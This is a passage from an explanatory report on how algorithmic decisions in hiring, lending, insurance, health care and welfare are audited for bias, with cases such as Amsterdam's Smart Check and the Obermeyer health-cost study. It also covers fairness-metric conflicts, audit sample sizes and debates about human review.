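Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine to run the department. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division for complicated, data-dependent investigations. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

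The department is therefore better equipped for the work it declined to do in 2025. It could, for example, ask vendors which New York employers use their tools and compare the answers with the published audits. But Levine's early work has also covered pricing, subscriptions and hidden fees, so the new staff can't spend all their time on hiring tools.

New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. The audit law's definition still lets private employers decide whether they need an audit, and the law still has no pass mark.

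### Other ways to test results

A New York employer could know about a large gap and still comply with Local Law 144. Illinois takes nearly the opposite approach. It doesn't require audits, but since January 2026 employers there have violated civil rights law if they use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect, or if they use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. An employer that doesn't test its tools could therefore break the law without knowing it. Connecticut will require notices to applicants from October 2027 but no audits, although courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in a discrimination case. Washington Legal Foundation recommends that employers test their tools even where no law requires it.

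Colorado's rules for insurers aim to combine measurement with a standard. A 2021 state law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms based on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race and other characteristics. Life insurers have had to document their tests for such discrimination since 2023, and the state extended its rules to car and health insurers in 2025. In a draft from 2023, the insurance regulator proposed a specific test for life insurance:

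1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address, because it usually doesn't ask.
2. It compares approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with the rate for white applicants.
3. If there is a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points, it tests which data contributed to the gap.

A test of this kind can flag gaps that the four-fifths guideline doesn't. If an insurer approved 95% of white applicants and 89% of Black applicants, the impact ratio would be 0.94, well above the guideline's threshold of 0.8. But the gap in approval rates would be six percentage points, and Black applicants would be refused more than twice as often (11% against 5%).

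In US lending, government examiners do the testing. They can demand a bank's files and compare refused applicants from one group with approved applicants from another who had similar incomes, debts and credit histories. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to collect data on race and sex but generally stops other lenders from asking, so examiners may have to estimate the race or sex of those lenders' applicants. A regulator with reason to believe that a lender has a pattern of discrimination must refer the case to the Justice Department. The lender doesn't choose the examiners or decide for them whether its software is covered.

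In July 2025, however, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. They can still look for different treatment of similar applicants. This matters especially for automated lending, because a model that doesn't use race will give two identical applications the same score. The hypothetical lender could pass a comparison of matched files even though it approves 70% of one group and 50% of the other. To challenge that gap, an examiner would have to ask whether the lender needs the inputs that cause it, which is part of the disparate-impact review that examiners were told to stop.

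The EU AI Act gives the main monitoring duty to the provider. Once the postponed rules apply, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life, and correct or withdraw it if it no longer complies with the act. Deployers must also monitor the system and report serious problems. A provider can see patterns across many employers that no single employer could, but it depends on them to report whom they hired. The act doesn't require the provider to use a particular measure, such as the impact ratio, or to publish its monitoring results.

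### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The EEOC then closed pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact, leaving the people who had filed them to sue on their own. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its regulations against disparate impact in federally funded programmes. In 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test from its lending rules, and the EEOC proposed withdrawing its employment guidelines.

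None of this repealed the underlying employment law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and neither a president nor an agency can remove it. States also continue to enforce their own laws, such as the one in Illinois. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate-impact provisions are one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated tools. Burrows says that software, like any other screening method, must measure what the job requires under the law.

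Private lawsuits are a weaker substitute for federal investigations. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, while a rejected applicant usually knows only their own result. A published audit could give that applicant the first sign of a pattern, but only for the groups it covers, and New York's audits don't cover age. In 2025, a federal judge in *Mobley v. Workday* let older applicants join a collective claim that Workday's software disadvantaged them because of their age. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether AI vendors can be liable for discrimination.

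The federal retreat could make employers more willing to publish audits, because a low ratio is less likely to lead to an EEOC investigation. It also gives them less reason to fix the tool. An employer that still wants to fix it can't adjust test scores by race, because the 1991 law prohibits that. The employer in the invented example therefore couldn't add points for Black women, but it could look for a criterion that lowers their selection rate without predicting performance, such as a penalty for gaps between jobs, and remove it for everyone.

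## What can an outcome audit detect, and what does it miss?

An outcome auditor can find unfair patterns that no reviewer could see in a single file. Researchers found one in a health-care algorithm used across the United States, and Amsterdam dropped a welfare-fraud system after measuring its results on live applications. But an auditor who measures the wrong result can miss a serious problem. Auditors also can't see what refused applicants would have done if accepted, often have too few cases, and may be testing a system that its developer has adjusted to pass the audit. Most of these limits have partial remedies, though some are expensive.

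### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Many US hospitals run programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs, and they use software to select the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

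Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer system by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients near the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

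The software did not use race. Its developer trained it to predict the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination reduced the care Black patients received. Accurate predictions of cost therefore underestimated their need.

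A doctor looking at one Black patient could hardly have noticed that white patients with the same score were healthier, because nothing in the patient's file shows it. Enrolment depended largely on how doctors responded to the scores, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. The researchers estimated that this share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would have been 29.2% if the patients with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

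Many auditors would have missed the problem too. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. One who calculated New York's impact ratio might even have concluded that the software favoured Black patients, since, judging by the study's figures, it automatically selected them at about 1.6 times the rate for white patients. But Black patients were sicker on average, so an even higher rate would have been fair. The gap appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health.

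They could do this because they had the software's inputs, its outputs, the quantity it predicted and the patients' medical records. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that ordinary records alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from a biased "label", the outcome a model learns to predict. Comparing the label with another measure of health can sometimes help tell the two apart.

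The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers later offered other organisations free help with biased health algorithms, according to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

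In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the software sold by its Optum subsidiary was not discriminatory, or stop using it. The company answered that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). That was true, but hospitals were using predicted cost to decide who needed care. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that New York's insurance regulator has since told insurers to test their own AI systems for bias and to look for a less biased alternative if they find a disproportionate effect.

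### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam designed Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of their investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real problems. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by three news organisations, describes the city's careful preparations. The model used 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age. The consulting firm Deloitte and several public bodies approved the project, though a council that included benefit recipients opposed it.

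The city also checked the model's results before launch. It ran the model on past applications and had experts recheck those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. It measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

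The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. They did the opposite for applications without problems. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

In 2023 the city tried the new model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more applications than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding those that needed investigation. In November the city official in charge stopped the pilot.

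Measuring Smart Check in live use revealed problems that the impact assessments, consultants and earlier tests had missed. An inspector who relied on documents could still be misled, because the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but keeps the pre-pilot claim that it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Before the Smart Check pilot, the city also tested its caseworkers' decisions and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The pilot did not show that caseworkers were fairer than Smart Check, but the city went back to them when it dropped the system. It promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. A city that tests only the algorithm may replace it with human decisions without measuring their bias.

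### When nobody learns the outcome

The hospital had health records for patients with both low and high scores, but a lender has no repayment records for people it refuses (the selective labels problem). If 6.7% of the hypothetical lender's approved borrowers in each group defaulted, the model would look equally accurate for both groups, even if 500 of the 600 people it wrongly refused were in one group. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls using data only from accepted people a "naive solution".

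Refused applicants may be riskier than approved applicants with the same records. A loan officer might, for example, have refused someone after a phone call revealed gambling debts that the file doesn't mention. An auditor who assumes that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones would miss this risk. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when decision-makers use unrecorded information, the data give only partial answers about a model's fairness and accuracy. A precise answer requires stronger assumptions, including that every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance.

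Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers, as the bail studies did, can partly show how refused applicants would have fared. Suppose two loan officers receive similar applications at random. Out of every 100, the strict officer approves 60, of whom three default, and the lenient officer approves 90, of whom 11 default. The lenient officer approved 30 more people and had eight more defaults, so about 22 people whom the strict officer would have refused repaid their loans.

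This calculation assumes that the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would. It also provides no information about the ten people whom even the lenient officer refuses. Chen, Li and Mao (*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, 2023) used the same kind of variation to train models as well as test them. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, 2025) applied it to New York City bail judges. They built algorithms that removed the measured discrimination and predicted misconduct more accurately.

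Full automation removes this remedy, because one model with one threshold leaves no strict and lenient officers to compare. The lender could instead approve a random sample of the people its model refuses. If it approved 200 of the 4,000, about 30 would repay and 170 would default, so the test would be expensive. It could limit the sample to people just below the threshold, but would then learn nothing about those further down. A welfare agency can more cheaply investigate a random sample of claims that its model did not flag, although this burdens honest claimants.

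Auditors can also calculate a range instead of a single answer, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops a way to do this. If 10% of approved applicants with certain records default, an auditor might assume that the rate for refused applicants with the same records is between 10% and 30%. The calculated range may be wrong if that assumption is wrong. But if the model treats one group worse at both ends of a plausible range, the lender can't dismiss the result on the grounds that refused applicants' outcomes are unknown.

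### When fairness measures conflict

Even an auditor who knew every outcome would still have to decide what equal treatment means. The table divides the lender's 1,000 errors between its two groups of applicants.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Would repay | 3,492 | 2,708 |
| Approved | 3,500 | 2,500 |
| Approved but default | 233 | 167 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 225 | 375 |
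| Share of approved applicants who default | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 15% | 15% |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 6.4% | 13.8% |
| Share of bad borrowers approved | 15.5% | 7.3% |

The model's outputs are equally calibrated, so an approval or a refusal implies the same chance of repayment in both groups. But people who would have repaid are more than twice as likely to be refused if they belong to the second group. The lender can correctly cite the calibration figures to defend its model, and a refused applicant can correctly cite the error rates to attack it.

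Adjusting the threshold can't make both kinds of measure equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that connects them. For a lender, it becomes

*b* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *g*)

Here *p* is the share of a group that would repay, *v* is the share of approved applicants who repay, *g* is the share of good borrowers refused and *b* is the share of bad borrowers approved. If the lender makes *v* and *g* the same for both groups, then *b* differs between them only because of *p*/(1 − *p*). This ratio is about 2.3 in the first group and 1.2 in the second, so the lender would approve bad borrowers from the first group at about twice the rate.

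Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as similar white defendants to be rated high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both statements could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates in the Florida data, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

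Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score can be calibrated and have balanced errors only if it predicts perfectly or if the outcome is equally common in both groups. The proof also applies to human decision-makers, so a lender can't avoid the conflict by replacing its model with loan officers.

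Two measures of bias also gave conflicting results in Amsterdam. When the first version of Smart Check flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong 39.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants, which suggests bias against the Dutch. But among applicants who did not need investigation, it flagged 43.9% of non-Dutch people and 25.9% of Dutch people. Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting widened the first gap and narrowed the second.

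A legislature can deal with this by deciding which error does the most harm and choosing a measure on that basis before anyone sees the results. Amsterdam focused on wrongful flags because investigations can be distressing for innocent people. Some difference between groups is mathematically unavoidable, but that doesn't justify every gap, because a better model could make fewer errors in both groups. The difference in outcomes may also come partly from biased records. Smart Check learned from past investigations, so if caseworkers had been too quick to find fault with one group, that group would have appeared to make more mistakes than it did.

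### How many cases does an audit need?

Small samples can hide a large gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two selection rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs roughly this many people in each group:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The impact ratio is 0.8 in every row of the table.

| Selection rates | People needed in each group |
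|---|---|
| 60% and 48% | about 270 |
| 20% and 16% | about 1,440 |
| 5% and 4% | about 6,700 |

The required sample grows because the gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to one. A lender that approves most applicants can easily collect enough cases, but an employer that interviews one applicant in twenty may never have enough. If that employer reports no significant gap, it may simply have had too few applicants to detect one.

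Small samples also produce false alarms if an auditor looks only at the ratio. Suppose a tool treats two groups identically and selects 5% of each on average. With 500 applicants per group, chance alone would push one group's impact ratio below 0.8 in about 40% of audits.

The Smart Check pilot may have had this problem. Suppose half of its 1,600 applicants were women, and it wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The difference would be 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.6. On those assumptions, the city could not have ruled out chance as the explanation. The city still had reason to stop the pilot, since the model was not meeting its other aims either.

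Pooling data from several years or employers gives an auditor more cases, but it can also hide one employer's discrimination among the others' fairer results. Comparing everyone's scores uses more information than counting the few people selected. Some problems also need less data to detect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method on the health-cost problem that Obermeyer and colleagues had found, and reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the less biased label. But the researchers already knew what the problem was, and an auditor usually doesn't.

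### Missing information about groups

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. When a lender hasn't asked applicants their race or ethnicity, the auditor may estimate it from names and addresses, and mistakes in those estimates make the groups look more alike. Suppose the lender approves 70% of one group and 50% of the other, and the auditor puts 20% of each group in the wrong one. The measured rates become 66% and 54%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.71 to 0.82, so the lender would pass the four-fifths guideline because of the auditor's errors. An auditor who knows the error rate, perhaps from a survey of some applicants, can correct for it.

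Privacy law can also keep outsiders from seeing the data. Amsterdam could not legally give Lighthouse Reports individual records, so the journalists designed tests that the city ran, and the city sent back the totals. This protected applicants, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. An independent body with legal access to the records could run such tests without relying on the deployer.

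Even with good records, an audit can miss unequal treatment of a group that nobody thinks to check. Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that the reweighting had made this worse. The city had not tested whether the system treated parents differently. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a correction for migrants as a whole might still leave migrant women worse off. Checking more groups and combinations would reveal more of these problems, but each combination contains fewer people, and more comparisons produce more false alarms.

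### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor whom the deployer chooses and pays has a reason to keep that client happy. Under New York City's Local Law 144, for example, employers choose their own auditors. The auditor can make a system look better without falsifying figures, by choosing a favourable period, combining two groups or measuring a result on which the system does well.

Deloitte, which approved Smart Check, had a €35,000 contract with Amsterdam. That doesn't show that the fee influenced the firm, since public bodies also approved the project and the city's own staff later reported the bad results. Obermeyer and colleagues were more clearly independent. They took no money from the manufacturer and did not contact it until they had finished the study. But they could do it only because a hospital gave them data, and few outside researchers get such access.

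A regulator could make auditors independent of the companies they audit by assigning them itself and paying them from a fee that all deployers share. It could also repeat a sample of audits, which would give auditors a reason not to be careless or defer to the client. Government lending examiners are already independent of the banks, although political leaders can narrow what the examiners look for.

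### Systems tuned to the test

A developer that knows what an auditor will measure can improve that number without improving decisions. Where New York's auditors compare scoring rates, for example, a vendor could adjust its model so that more women score just above the median. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, the published ratio would improve but no more women would get an interview.

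Tuning can mislead honest developers as well. Amsterdam's team adjusted Smart Check to remove one gap in past applications. The adjustment worked in testing, but the results did not carry over to new applicants. The reason is unclear from the news investigation. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants, or the adjustment may have fitted chance patterns in the old data.

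Auditors can make it harder to tune a system to pass an audit by keeping test cases secret and choosing the audit period after it has ended. Measuring what happened to real applicants helps most. If the auditor counts interviews, an employer can raise women's ratio only by changing who gets interviewed.

### Errors that averages hide

A lender could get an impact ratio close to 1.0 by choosing applicants at random. Equal selection rates don't show that the right people were selected, so an auditor also has to measure errors. But comparing error rates can still miss mistakes that affect each group equally. If the lender's model wrongly refuses 50 people in each group because their income dipped while they cared for a parent, the comparison will show no difference.

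Auditors can look for such clusters by breaking results down by circumstances as well as by race and sex. Complaints can help them decide where to look. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, a trade article, recommends that insurers track complaints because they may reveal problems that don't show up in overall figures. But rare mistakes may never form a pattern. If the lender has confused one applicant's file with that of someone who shares her name, a statistical comparison is unlikely to reveal the error.

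### The model's results and the final decisions

An auditor who tests only the model may miss disparities in the final decisions. Suppose the lender's model approves 3,000 of the 5,000 people in each group, for an impact ratio of 1.0. Loan officers then reject 150 of the approved applicants from the first group and 750 from the second. The final approval rates are 57% and 45%, and the ratio falls to 0.79, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths guideline even though the model alone would pass.

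People can also reduce a tool's disparities. Researchers calculated that screeners at Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline more than halved the racial gap that the tool would have produced alone. Gillis, writing for ECGI, argues that regulators should distinguish "automation", in which a system's output takes effect directly, from "assistance", in which it informs a person. For assistance, she wants regulators to monitor the whole decision-making process.

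An auditor who measures only final decisions cannot tell whether a gap came from the model or the staff. The lender should therefore record the model's output, the officer's decision and any later change on appeal. In a welfare system, the record should also include investigations. Smart Check did not reject anyone, and several employees handled a flagged application before a final decision. But an innocent applicant whom investigators visited at home was harmed even if the city later paid the benefit.

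### Harm before the audit is finished

Suppose a software update in January causes the lender to wrongly refuse an extra 50 people a month. If an annual audit covers the calendar year and the auditor reports at the end of the following March, the lender will have wrongly refused an extra 750 people before it learns of the problem. Research can take longer. Obermeyer and colleagues studied patients from 2013 to 2015 and published their results in October 2019.

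A deployer can reduce the delay by testing a system on past cases before launch and then using it on a limited number of live ones, as Amsterdam did. It can also check results more often if it handles enough cases. The lender could check monthly, because it receives about 417 applications a month from each group and needs 270 to detect an impact ratio of 0.8 when it approves 60% of one group and 48% of the other. An employer that receives a similar number of applications but interviews only 5% of applicants would need 6,700 from each group, which would take about 16 months to collect.

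More frequent checks produce more false alarms. A lender that ran a separate test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have about a 46% chance of at least one in a year. It could respond to the first warning by having staff examine recent refusals, and suspend the model if the next month's figures showed the same gap.

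## What does each rule give the person affected?

A person wrongly refused a loan probably cares more about her own application than about the lender's error rate. Human review can give her a hearing, a reason she can dispute, and someone with the power to change the decision, if the reviewer really examines her case. An outcome audit can show that the lender's system treats people like her badly, but it rarely shows that the decision about her was wrong. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) argues that the law should still focus on improving the system, because reviewers can help one person while making decisions worse overall.

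### A judgment of one's own case

Philosophers use the term "individual justice" for the idea that people are entitled to a decision on the merits of their own case. Aristotle wrote that we should treat like cases alike, but also that general rules can't settle every question about human behaviour. A model treats like cases alike when it gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded data, but it can't make an exception for someone because of facts that weren't recorded.

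Suppose two of the hypothetical lender's applicants have the same income, debts and missed payments. One spent the year caring for a parent and has since gone back to work, while the other lost a job and is still looking for one. If the data don't include the reason for the drop in income, both get the same score. Requiring the model to treat similar people similarly wouldn't help, since the two applicants' data are identical. A reviewer can tell them apart only by looking at information the model didn't use.

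Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that relying too much on quantifiable data changes the decision itself. A lender might set out to judge whether someone is reliable and end up counting missed payments. But Solove and Matsumi warn that people often do badly at reviewing an algorithm's output, so a reviewer may not make up for what the data leave out.

A hearing is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to answer. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on Colorado's draft rules that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed in October 2026. If an employer tells a rejected applicant only that it considered "employment information", she has nothing to check. If it says its records show four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve, she can dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement. Thornhill also wants deployers to explain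 separately what produced the output and why they acted on it. For example, high debts might explain a loan applicant's low score, but the lender chose to refuse everyone who scored below a threshold.

Public officials may owe people this attention even when the computer is right. In the UK, an official with legal discretion must not "fetter" it, for instance by blindly following a policy, or pass it to an outsider without legal permission. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, conclude that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaks these rules. The fault is in how the official decided, so it remains even if the answer is correct. The argument is still largely untested. Zerilli and colleagues found that procedural fairness problems caused by automation bias had not become a major concern in any of the six other countries they looked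 at.

### Do affected people prefer a human?

Some people object to automated decisions in principle. Huq quotes a 2018 study led by Reuben Binns, in which some participants thought "the very idea of an algorithmic system making an important decision" from past data was unfair. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, report that most earlier research also found a preference for human decision-makers over fully automated systems. Participants thought a person could consider things that are hard to measure and would be easier to persuade. The second reason explains why someone would want a review but doesn't show that reviews are fair, since a person with a weak case may also hope to persuade an official.

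Mandatory review usually produces a mixed decision, in which a person works with a machine's output. The evidence on how fair people find these decisions is less clear. Two earlier experiments found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and human-supervised automation. A third found that a mixed process could seem fairer for simple tasks. For complex tasks, participants preferred the mixed process only when they could compare it directly with the alternative.

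Yurrita and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied a system for finding illegal holiday rentals, based on one that Amsterdam had proposed. They interviewed 21 people who let out their properties, then ran an experiment with 223 participants. Each participant read about a city that used either a fully automated process or one that combined a person with an AI system. Participants rated the mixed process as more capable and more benevolent. They probably also rated it higher on integrity, but that result came from an exploratory analysis. Those who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also tended to consider the process fairer. The type of model and the source of its data made no clear difference on their own.

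These ratings measure how people respond to being told that a person is involved, not whether that person corrects anything. A lender might get the same ratings with a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each file. Participants who agreed with the city's rental policy also seemed to see the process as fairer, so their ratings partly reflected their opinion of the policy. The preference for people may not last. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually call for governments to use AI to make decisions.

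### Who takes the blame?

Review is also supposed to give the affected person someone who answers for the decision. But the reviewer may take the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology instead of the person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

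One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had let a clogged pipe cause problems for weeks rather than shut down the reactor.

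A loan officer could end up in a similar position. If the lender's refusals turn out to be discriminatory, the lender can point out that an officer approved each one. But the officer didn't choose the model, the threshold, or the number of files to review in a day.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested how people assign responsibility in this kind of case. In four experiments, 1,801 participants considered a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, when it was unclear which member had caused it. Participants rated a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the other team member was an AI than when it was another person. This happened even when participants imagined being the employee. They seemed to shift responsibility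 to the human because they thought the AI had less freedom to choose its actions.

This can be consistent with Albright's view that Kentucky judges could share the blame by following a recommendation. A recommendation may reduce the blame a judge faces compared with deciding alone, even if a machine takes less of the blame than a human colleague would. The bank experiments used imaginary cases and compared team members with each other, so they don't show how people would divide blame between a loan officer and the bank.

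Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that agencies and software vendors can use human oversight to avoid accountability. Goldenfein points out in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that the effect depends on the reviewer's legal role, since a law can treat a reviewer as the final decision-maker, the operator of a system, or one input in a supply chain. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated drone, and recommends designing oversight so that people have the knowledge and control that moral responsibility requires.

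By that standard, it is reasonable to hold an officer responsible for ignoring a letter in the file, but not for a threshold that management set. An applicant also gains little from having a named officer to blame if the lender escapes liability as a result. The officer may be able to approve the applicant's loan but can't change the model, and probably couldn't compensate everyone it has harmed.

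### Huq's case for a better machine

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, takes up a case that the data scientist Cathy O'Neil described. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one official took the trouble to look into the result. The case seems to show why people need a right to a human decision, but Huq rejects that conclusion. His argument, which concerns decisions by government, runs roughly as follows:

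1. People design every model, choose its data and maintain it, so no decision is free of human involvement. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to human judgment after the machine has classified someone.
2. Accuracy can't justify such a right. For tasks that both can do, machines generally make fewer errors than people.
3. Dignity can't justify it either. An official who sizes someone up in a few minutes, and perhaps dislikes her, may humiliate her more than a computer would.
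4. The chance to give reasons is a stronger ground, because the person may know something that the machine's data leave out. But reviewers add errors as well as correcting them, and people with bad cases will appeal too. If the data are incomplete, it is better to improve them for everyone.
5. The state often acts without giving reasons for each decision, and a model's designers can build reasons into it in advance. Predicting from group patterns isn't wrong in itself, and a machine can also use evidence about the individual.
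6. Excessive trust in machines and the growing power of those who own them are real concerns, but scattered individuals with a right to appeal are poorly placed to fix them. Regular audits would be one better answer to excessive trust.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, so the right covers more than the statistical calibration described in the previous section. Huq would not use machines where there is no good measure of what they are supposed to predict, or where the decision requires moral judgment.

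Huq cites US federal sentencing as evidence for the fourth step. In 2005, the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, a simple formula for calculating punishments. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. This shows that discretion can make treatment less equal. It is weaker evidence about errors, because people disagree about what the right sentence is.

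Much of the later evidence supports Huq, including the finding that most bail judges in one city did worse than an algorithm. The Allegheny County screeners are a counterexample, but they had heard the callers' allegations. So Huq's argument is strongest where a reviewer sees only the data the machine used.

The claim that better data would make review unnecessary is harder to accept. The lender could add a question about caring for relatives, but the next applicant's income may have dropped because of a flood or a payroll mistake. Huq replies that the law often fixes the relevant facts in advance, so an unusual excuse makes no difference. That reply doesn't cover Taylor's case. The background check had flagged her in error, so she needed no excuse, and even the strictest rule gives the wrong answer if someone applies it to the wrong facts.

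Huq argues that a mistake alone does not establish that the state wronged Taylor. That depends on whether the system that classified her was flawed. He compares this to criminal trials, in which the state accepts some risk of convicting innocent people. But a convicted person can usually appeal, so accepting that a system will make mistakes doesn't require leaving known mistakes uncorrected.

### Who asks for a review?

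If review is available only on request, its effect depends on who uses it. Huq expects wealth, social class and knowledge to influence who appeals. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of exam grades where most objections come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades. Human reviewers may then raise some of those grades wrongly and increase the number of errors.

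The hypothetical lender refuses 4,000 people, of whom 600 would have repaid. Suppose reviewers reverse 60% of the wrong refusals they see and 10% of the right ones.

| Who appeals | Wrong refusals appealed | Right refusals appealed | Errors corrected | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of everyone refused | 30 | 170 | 18 | 17 |
| 5% of the wrongly refused, 10% of the rightly refused | 30 | 340 | 18 | 34 |
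| 20% of the wrongly refused, 5% of the rightly refused | 120 | 170 | 72 | 17 |

The same reviewers barely change accuracy in the first row, reduce it in the second and improve it considerably in the third. Huq's objection is therefore strongest where people can't easily tell whether they have a good case. If the lender gave clear reasons, its results might move closer to the third row, because applicants could see whether it had made a mistake. Even in the third row, 528 of the 600 people whom the lender wrongly refused still have no loan.

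The share of appeals that succeed can also give a misleading error rate. The 90% error rate alleged against UnitedHealth's private Medicare plans, for example, is based only on denials that patients appealed. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100, and 90 appeals succeed. If those 90 reversals were correct, at least 9% of all the denials were wrong. The figure would be 99% if every unappealed denial was also wrong.

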